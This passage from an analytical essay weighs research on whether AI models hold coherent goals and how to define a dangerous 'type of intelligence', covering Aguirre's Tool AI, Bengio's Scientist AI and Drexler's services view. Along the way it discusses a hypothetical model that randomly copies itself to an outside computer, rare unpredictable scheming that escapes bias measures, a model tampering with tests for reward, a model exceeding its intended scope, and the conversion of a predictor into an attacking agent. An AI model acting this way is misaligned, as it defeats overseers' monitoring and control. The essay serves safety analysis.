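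However, a consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't necessarily motivate a model to do anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models and correctly predicted 94% of held-back choices. They then entered the models in writing competitions in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Blind judges preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore consequences altogether. But their rankings did not work as goals in this setting, and a paperclip maximiser would pose little threat if its preference for paperclips didn't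 make it work harder to get them.

Preferences that pass one test of consistency can fail another. If someone would pay $200 for one hotel room and $150 for a second, they should be indifferent between the first room and the second room plus $50. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models for such figures and found large, persistent contradictions that no single utility function could reproduce. However, the models were judging what a person would pay, not reporting what they wanted. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, found only moderate coherence in models' decisions under uncertainty, according to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues.

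Economists who apply their own tests have reached different conclusions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) broadly supports treating models as agents with stable preferences, and reports that fine-tuning can set a model's tolerance for risk very precisely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results depend on the prompt, the model and the subject, and so are not evidence of a stable utility function. The evidence for growing coherence is good for simple choices between two options, but much weaker for the claim the risk argument depends on, that a single ranking of preferences guides what a system does across very different situations.

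### From scattered errors to scattered goals

Error-incoherence has a different weakness as evidence about goals, because it can rise while a system becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.30, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.08. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though variance falls by almost three-quarters. RobertM imagines a model with very low variance and far lower bias, which would hardly ever fail but would count as almost wholly "incoherent". One of the researchers replied that this would still be better, because the rare failures would not all serve the same wrong goal.

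That reply is not always correct. Suppose a model does its assigned job on 95% of attempts and copies itself to an outside computer on the other 5%, which occur at random. All its failures serve the same end, yet its error-incoherence is 95%, because its total error on the Brier score is 0.10 and its squared bias is only 0.005. In the same discussion, the researcher said that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the same task always triggers the scheme, but a schemer that acted rarely and unpredictably would have high error-incoherence.

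Scattered answers can also come from a system with a steady goal. A doctor who can't decide between two diagnoses wants the patient to recover in either case. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) distinguishes a model that loses track of something it read earlier, a model that never looks for information it needs, and a model that understands the situation and makes a bad choice anyway. Only the third has a problem with its values. The post suggests repeating the crucial information just before the decision. If the model then behaves well, its values were probably fine and it had lost track of the information.

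In Vending-Bench, an AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine company over a very long period. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the model's working memory filling up.

Random errors are also easier to remove than a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the earlier table, averaging ten attempts cut the scattered model's error by about two-thirds, but it would not reduce the steady model's error. The researchers note that an agent usually can't undo its actions and try again. But it could draft a plan ten times and compare the drafts before acting, which would make it better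 at pursuing whatever goal the drafts shared, good or bad.

On some long tasks, results no longer vary much between runs. GPT-6 Astra's attacks on the simulated company network typically lasted almost two days, yet every run that finished succeeded. Error-incoherence is undefined here because there is no error to divide up. A model can therefore pursue a goal consistently over a long task, at least when people assign the goal.

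Training could also supply a harmful objective by mistake. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is a model's failure to do what its training rewards, and the second is the training's failure to reward what the developers intended. Greater capability should reduce the first part, along with the variance, but it does not correct a badly chosen reward. As far as they could tell, the rewards in their experiments were sound, so their measurements barely reflect this danger. If developers reward a model for passing tests and it can pass by tampering with them, a more capable and consistent model will tamper more reliably. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still have a terrible utility function.

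## Can a "wrong type of intelligence" be defined?

A system that chose rationally in every respect but wanted something terrible would have nothing wrong with its intelligence. Yet many worries about AI seem to concern the kind of mind a system has as well as what it wants. Making such a worry precise requires defining that kind of mind. A useful definition would pass four tests.

1. It names a property of a system's ability, not only of its goal.
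2. It means more than "unlike ours".
3. People can measure it.
4. It predicts harm better than overall capability does.

The last test has a simple form. Let $H$ be serious harm, $c$ a system's overall capability on some general index, and $x$ the property in the definition. The test requires

$$P(H\mid c,x)>P(H\mid c),$$

so that if two systems are equally capable and only one has the property, that one is more dangerous. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check this against, so the evidence has to come from argument and from smaller failures.

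It also helps to try each definition on the same four systems: the chess engine Stockfish, a strong theorem prover such as AlphaProof, a current general agent such as GPT-6 Astra with access to a computer, and an imagined paperclip maximiser that outperforms people at everything. A definition isn't much use if it counts Stockfish as the wrong type of intelligence or fails to count the maximiser.

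### Missing reflection and lopsided ability

Müller and Cannon's objection suggests defining the wrong type of intelligence as skill at finding means without the capacity to ask whether an end is worth pursuing. This definition describes the ability itself and doesn't depend on a comparison with people, many of whom rarely ask that question either. But it covers Stockfish and AlphaProof, which lack the capacity completely and threaten nobody. It might also exclude the paperclip maximiser, which could have the capacity and still judge every alternative goal by how many paperclips it would produce.

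The capacity is also hard to measure. A language model can write a thoughtful essay about its goals whether or not the essay affects what it does next. Researchers could give an agent a task, let it discover halfway through that the task is harmful, and see whether it stops. But it might stop because it already had another goal that outweighed the task, rather than because it had reflected.

The wrong type of intelligence could also be defined as one whose capability profile is unlike ours, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence. They don't propose this definition, and it fails because it only describes a difference from us. They point out that a dolphin could just as fairly hold our poor performance in its environment against us. People can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

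"Lopsided" sounds more neutral than "strange", but calling an intelligence lopsided requires a common scale for its abilities. An exam mark of 60% cannot be compared directly with a chess rating of 2987. Converting both into ranks among humans would provide a common scale, but it would make humans the standard again. Ranking a system among other AI models would avoid this, but the result would change with every new release.

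Uneven ability is a poor guide to danger, since the chess engine Stockfish is more uneven than any language model and is harmless. Danger depends much more on which abilities are strong, as in the arguments about hacking and persuasion, but a list of dangerous skills doesn't define a type of intelligence.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023; current text March 2025) reads AGI as standing for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are high in all three. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but has little autonomy or intelligence, and AlphaGo is highly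 capable at one game.

This definition means more than "unlike ours", because Aguirre says that only people currently combine the three properties at a high level. On his account, the most dangerous machine would resemble us more than a chess engine does.

Aguirre would use the law to steer companies away from the combination. The makers of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm it caused even if nobody proved they were at fault. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had adequate guarantees of safety and control. He wants what he calls "Tool AI" instead. People would make the important decisions, and any system that acted for itself would come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe the figure. The best reason would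 be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Aguirre says researchers can already prove such things about short programs, and he hopes AI will extend the method to long ones.

The main objection is that the three properties are hard to separate. In a footnote, Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems that plan badly, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both restrictions would make a system less dangerous but also less useful, and a competitor could offer the same system without them.

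Autonomy can change while capability stays fixed. A language model that only answers questions becomes far more autonomous when a developer connects it to a computer and leaves it running overnight. Because the properties don't always rise together, the definition adds information to a capability score, which is a good reason to think it predicts loss of control better than capability alone. The example also shows that autonomy depends partly on permissions and software rather than on how the model thinks.

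The definition predicts misuse less well. Aguirre himself would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. The definition also can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol often exceeded its intended scope in OpenAI's tests while GPT-6 Astra, which has the same general score, never did. Something other than breadth, competence and independence caused that difference, most likely training.

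Nobody has an agreed scale for measuring autonomy or generality. Aguirre's regulations would therefore also limit computation, to a total of $10^{27}$ operations for producing a model's output, including its training, and $10^{20}$ operations per second while it runs. These quantities are easy to count, but he calls them a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

### Ability organised as an agent

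The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues divide the problem differently. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has almost no affordances. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. An image classifier that reports the most probable label isn't goal-directed, but one that artificially gives one label double weight is, because it prefers that label.

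Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three pillars to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Breadth is not one of the pillars. A system could understand almost everything and still be safe if it had no goals and could do little. They call their design for such a system Scientist AI. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, bases the design on the principle that an AI can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about how it turns out.

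Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the current version.

- **Rewriting the data.** Software turns most of the training text into statements about who said what. "AI will never surpass humans" becomes a record that a certain author wrote this on a certain date. Whether the claim is true becomes a separate question, to which the system assigns a probability. A character's plea not to be switched off is then evidence to explain, and not a line to imitate.
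- **Training a predictor.** The system learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given the data and some starting assumptions. Training never rewards it for what happens after it answers. If a forecast of a bank run helped to cause one, the predictor would gain nothing.
- **Checking each answer.** Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the answer would raise the odds of harm compared with silence. If the chance of harm is 1% with silence and 3% with the answer, the odds roughly triple. A rule that allowed them at most to double would block the answer.
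- **Keeping action separate.** Ordinary code, which people can inspect, does any searching or acting, subject to the same check.

The last two steps would let the predictor supervise other AI systems. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate program compares the forecasts with safety limits before allowing the installation.

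A predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this at any stage of training:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R.$$

They sort possible predictors into groups with similar training error. $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. If $R$ is one in a million and $C$ is 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

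They expect $R$ to be tiny because a disaster would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a plot needs the predictor to overlook danger in 20 separate answers, with a 10% chance each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is $10^{-20}$. If they all follow from one mistaken belief, it could be as high as 10%. The mathematical appendix acknowledges a similar problem, noting that the argument weakens if the dangerous errors lie in directions that training hardly penalises. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the data contain too little information to reveal a hazard. Nobody has yet built the whole system, and the paper lists requirements for the software that rewrites the data but gives no finished algorithm.

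The most serious objection is that someone could easily turn the predictor into an agent. A user could ask what a person trying to seize a power station would do next, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program could run this loop without the user. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 paper. They propose having another copy of the predictor check each question and answer for danger, and they add that laws and treaties would also be necessary. The check should work well when a company runs the system on its own computers, but it would do little against a thief who copied the predictor and left out the check.

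A related objection is that useful systems have to run experiments, call on other programs and adapt to what they find. Bengio and colleagues reply that the surrounding code can do all this while the predictor only predicts. But their safety argument covers the predictor, not the agents people might build around it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as the direction of its current research.

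The ease of this conversion matters more for a definition than the theorem does. The same predictor, with the same knowledge, could sit inside a harmless forecasting service or an agent attacking a power station. "Organised as an agent" therefore describes the assembled system. Being organised this way probably does predict loss of control better than capability alone, since a system with no preferences has no reason to resist correction.

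### Intelligence as a resource

Eric Drexler thinks the mistake begins with talking about "an intelligence" at all. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* argues that intelligence is a resource for solving problems, and that people ordinarily use the word for two different properties. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly and adults intelligent because of what they can already do. Even a person can have one property without the other. An expert with a certain kind of amnesia, for example, may keep great skill but learn nothing new.

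People normally learn while doing things, but AI developers usually separate the two. They train a model, test it, and then run many copies that don't change until the next update. One model can pass work to another, and developers can combine a vision model with a language model or a vehicle controller. Drexler sees this as a pool of services, with no single being that could want anything. Such services could automate AI research without any machine trying to improve itself.

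One objection is that a collection of services can plan as a whole even if no part of it does, as in Carlsmith's planner made of four programs. Another is that customers want agents. Aguirre notes that AI companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". Drexler accepts that powerful agents are possible but thinks they add surprisingly little, because other arrangements are just as capable and easier to manage. People may buy agents for convenience, so their popularity doesn't refute this, but it suggests that the safer arrangement won't be adopted by default. A pool of services that rapidly improved AI could also outpace human supervision without having that as a goal.

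In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) rejects any attempt to separate intelligence from agency. He lists 13 attributes that a generally intelligent machine would need, including autonomy, self-motivation, imagination and lifelong learning, and claims that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all of them. These attributes would also let the machine deceive and disobey. He thinks the best anyone can hope for is "bounded alignment", where the machine behaves acceptably almost all the time to almost everyone it affects, like well-behaved people and trained animals.

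Part of this conclusion follows from Minai's definition of general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, which excludes even a brilliant system if it has no interests of its own. The robot waiter is a better argument, because a restaurant does need someone who can cope when a customer faints or the kitchen catches fire. Coping requires the robot to form plans that nobody gave it, but it doesn't obviously require the robot to want anything for itself. The example is even weaker evidence about a system that forecasts the effects of a drug.

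### Ability without wisdom

Much human folly comes from clever people who don't recognise the limits of their knowledge. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) think AI has the same weakness. In their account, wisdom is for problems that calculation can't settle, such as a choice between values with no common scale or a situation far outside anyone's experience. People handle these with rules of thumb and with stories about what might happen. They also need metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage their own thinking. They use it to judge when to look for more information, which rule to follow when two conflict, and when an answer makes no sense.

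In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust whoever knows most" are both sensible rules, and the cardiologist has to see which one applies.

Part of this ability is easy to measure. If a system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Overconfidence can cause accidents in a simple way. An agent that is right with probability $p$, where a mistake costs $L$ and asking a person costs $k$, should ask when

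$$(1-p)L>k.$$

With $L=100$, $k=20$ and a true $p$ of 0.7, the expected loss from going ahead is 30, so the agent should ask. If it believes $p$ is 0.9, it calculates an expected loss of 10 and goes ahead.

Wisdom as a whole is much harder to measure, because the assessor has to judge the reasoning as well as the outcome. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving models detailed new dilemmas, including some about the model's own conduct, and having people score their reasoning. They also suggest training a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility and then to act accordingly. Developers could also add checkpoints at which a model with low confidence stops, reconsiders or seeks outside confirmation.

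They hope that wise reasoning could partly replace the attempt to give machines the right values. People disagree about values, and today's values may be wrong, so locking them into a machine could hold back moral progress. A wise machine might instead avoid any action that is harmful by even one of several conflicting moral standards.

But knowing one's limits is useful for any goal. A paperclip maximiser that overestimated its strength might try to seize a factory too early and get caught, whereas one that knew its limits would wait until it could succeed. A preference for refraining from harmful acts is different, since a maximiser would count each day of restraint as lost production, but that preference is itself a value.

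Johnson and colleagues ask whether someone could turn wise AI to malicious ends, and leave the question open. They note that people with better metacognition tend to care more about the common good. But people bring social feelings to their reflections, and a correlation found in humans may not hold in machines, as with the correlations behind IQ scores. The researchers also reply that the realistic alternative is machines that are more capable but lack wisdom, which would surely cause more everyday accidents. Poor self-knowledge is therefore a defect of intelligence, and it should predict accidents better than overall capability does. But it doesn't predict deliberate harm, and correcting it could make a hostile system more dangerous.

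### Ability that serves a bad goal

The remaining candidate is ability used to pursue a bad goal. In the formula for expected utility, an agent forecasts outcomes with $p(o\mid a)$ and values them with $u(o)$. If an engineer replaces $u$ with $-u$, the agent will pursue whatever it used to avoid, with the same forecasts and the same skill at searching. For example, an engineer can make a chess engine try to lose by reversing the scores it gives to finished games. Losing to an opponent who is also trying to lose requires just as much understanding of chess as winning does.

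So this definition fails the requirement to name a property of the ability. It does best at predicting harm, though partly because a "bad" goal usually means one whose pursuit would hurt people. It is also hard to measure, since observers have to infer the goal from behaviour.

In real networks, the same parameters hold a model's skills and its habits, so there is no separate $u$ that an engineer can reverse. Fine-tuning a language model on flawed code, for example, can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. This makes the goal harder to find and correct, but a goal is still not a type of intelligence.

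### Types of intelligence and whole systems

The table shows which of the four systems each definition picks out.

| Definition | Chess engine | Theorem prover | Current general agent | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reflect on its goals | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Not necessarily |
| Lopsided profile | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less so | Not necessarily |
| Autonomous, general and highly capable | No | No | To a large extent | Yes |
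| Organised as an agent | Only within the game | Only within the proof | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't know its own limits | Not within chess | No, if software checks its proofs | Partly | No |
| Serves a bad goal | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

The chess engine and the theorem prover are agents only within their own domains. Bengio and colleagues accept that people might safely operate narrow agents like these, but warn that several could act together.

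One way to distinguish a type of intelligence from a description of a whole system is to ask what a model would keep if its parameters were copied into a different program. It would keep its pattern of strengths and weaknesses and most of its overconfidence, but lose its access to a bank account and its permission to work unsupervised. Its goals would only partly carry over, because it would keep habits from training but lose its instructions.

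| Definition | Property of the ability? | More than "unlike ours"? | Measurable? | Predicts harm beyond capability? | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reflect on its goals | Yes | Yes | Barely | No | A type of intelligence |
| Lopsided profile | Yes | Only without a human standard | Partly | No, unless it names the skills | A type of intelligence |
| Autonomous, general and highly capable | Partly | Yes | Partly | Probably, for loss of control | A whole system |
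| Organised as an agent | Partly | Yes | Partly | Probably, for loss of control | A whole system |
| Doesn't know its own limits | Yes | Yes | Partly | For accidents | A type of intelligence |
| Serves a bad goal | No | Yes | Poorly | Yes | A system's goal |

No candidate passes all four tests. Those that describe a type of intelligence either include harmless programs or miss the paperclip maximiser. The candidates that reliably pick out the maximiser describe its goal or the whole machine. "The wrong type of intelligence" can have a coherent meaning, and the best candidate is poor knowledge of one's own limits. But that meaning fits a careless adviser better than a machine that takes over the world. The maximiser is a broadly capable agent with a bad goal, and the combination makes it dangerous.
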